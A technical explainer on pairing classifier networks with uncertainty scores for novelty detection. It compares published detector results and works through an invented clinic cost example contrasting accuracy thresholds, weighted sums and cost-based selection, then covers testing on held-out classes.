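A network's flags depend on its uncertainty score, so the comparison should be between pairs of a network and a score. Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors, or methods of computing a score, on each of their 56 networks, and no detector was best for all of them. ReAct and SCALE, which adjust a network's features before computing a score, became markedly worse at detecting novel inputs with the training methods that gave the highest accuracy, while KLM did not decline at all.

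Colombo and colleagues' results show that changing the score can reverse the choice between two networks. They compared text classifiers built on the language models BERT and RoBERTa. The RoBERTa classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate on average over four tasks. The table gives the average novelty AUROCs for both.

| Score | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.896 | 0.914 |
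| Energy | 0.897 | 0.917 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.959 | 0.917 |
| TRUSTED | 0.974 | 0.963 |

TRUSTED, their own score, averages the features from all of a network's layers and measures how close the result is to the center of the training data. A developer who tested only the top probability would choose RoBERTa, which is more accurate and detects novel texts better with that score. With TRUSTED, both networks detect novel texts much better, but BERT is one point of AUROC ahead. The developer then has to decide whether that point is worth losing about one point of accuracy.

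### Three rules for the final choice

Suppose, with invented figures, that a clinic has four candidate networks, each already paired with its best score. Each network flags 5% of familiar inputs, and these include a quarter of the familiar inputs it gets wrong. Reviewers are always right, a review costs $20, and an error costs $1,000. The table shows costs for 10,000 inputs.

| Network | Accuracy | Novel inputs flagged | Cost, 1% novel | Cost, 10% novel | Cost, 30% novel |
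|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 94% | 30% | $526,000 | $1,120,000 | $2,440,000 |
| Q | 92% | 50% | $655,000 | $1,059,000 | $1,957,000 |
| R | 91% | 45% | $734,000 | $1,176,000 | $2,157,000 |
| S | 88% | 65% | $937,000 | $1,182,000 | $1,726,000 |

The clinic could set a minimum accuracy and, among the networks that meet it, choose the one that flags the most novel inputs. With a minimum of 90%, it would choose Q. This rule is easy to explain and suits a clinic that has to meet a fixed standard. But a small change in the minimum can change the choice. At 93% the clinic would choose P, and at 88% it would choose S.

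A weighted sum lets a gain in flagging make up for a loss of accuracy. With equal weights, S wins easily, because the networks differ by 35 points in flagging and only 6 in accuracy. S stays ahead until accuracy has about 79% of the total weight, Q wins between 79% and 91%, and P wins above that. By using equal weights, the clinic would accept six points less accuracy than P offers without anyone having decided that the better flagging is worth it. A combined metric such as AUGRC also fixes the trade-off in advance.

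The clinic could instead discard any network that another beats on both measures, then compare the costs of the rest. Q beats R on both, so the clinic can discard R before anyone has to agree on weights or costs. Of the remaining networks, P has the lowest cost if 1% of inputs are novel, Q if 10% are and S if 30% are. With 1% novel inputs, the clinic would choose a different network under each of the three rules: Q with a 90% minimum, S with equal weights and P by cost.

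In this example, each network's cost is a weighted sum, with weights that depend on the share of novel inputs. P has the lowest cost when that share is below about 7%, Q when it is between 7% and 17%, and S when it is above 17%. The clinic can choose P without knowing the exact share if it is confident that fewer than 5% of its inputs will be novel.

Comparing costs after discarding the weakest networks seems the best of the three rules when a clinic can estimate its costs, but the clinic shouldn't discard networks too quickly. Q beats R by one point in accuracy and five in flagging, and those differences could be chance if the clinic tested only one seed of each. R's uncertainty scores might also be better at ranking its errors. If flagging caught 40% of R's errors on familiar inputs instead of 25%, R would cost about $600,000 with 1% novel inputs, less than Q. The clinic should therefore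 also compare how many errors on familiar inputs remain after review for each network.

### Testing the choice on untouched data

The more candidates developers compare, the more likely it is that the best result is partly due to luck. Suppose they test 20 combinations of a network and an uncertainty score, all of which would flag 50% of novel inputs in the long run. If each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the best combination will appear to flag about 56%. Measuring that combination again on new data removes this bias.

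The new data should include familiar inputs and novel classes that played no part in choosing the network. A developer whose data covers eight skin diagnoses could leave out two to compare the candidates and a third for the final test. Testing on new photographs of the same two diagnoses would be weaker, because a score might happen to work well on those two.

After choosing a network, developers will probably want to train it on all eight diagnoses. No diagnosis is then held out, so they need images of other conditions to test the finished network. They also need to set its threshold again, because the scores may have changed.

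Once the network is in use, a clinic can look for missed novel inputs by having people check a random sample of the inputs the system accepted. In the earlier example with 1% novel inputs, the system accepted 9,465 inputs, of which 60 were novel. A random sample of 500 would contain only about three novel inputs, so the clinic would need a much larger sample, or several months of checks, to measure the miss rate well.
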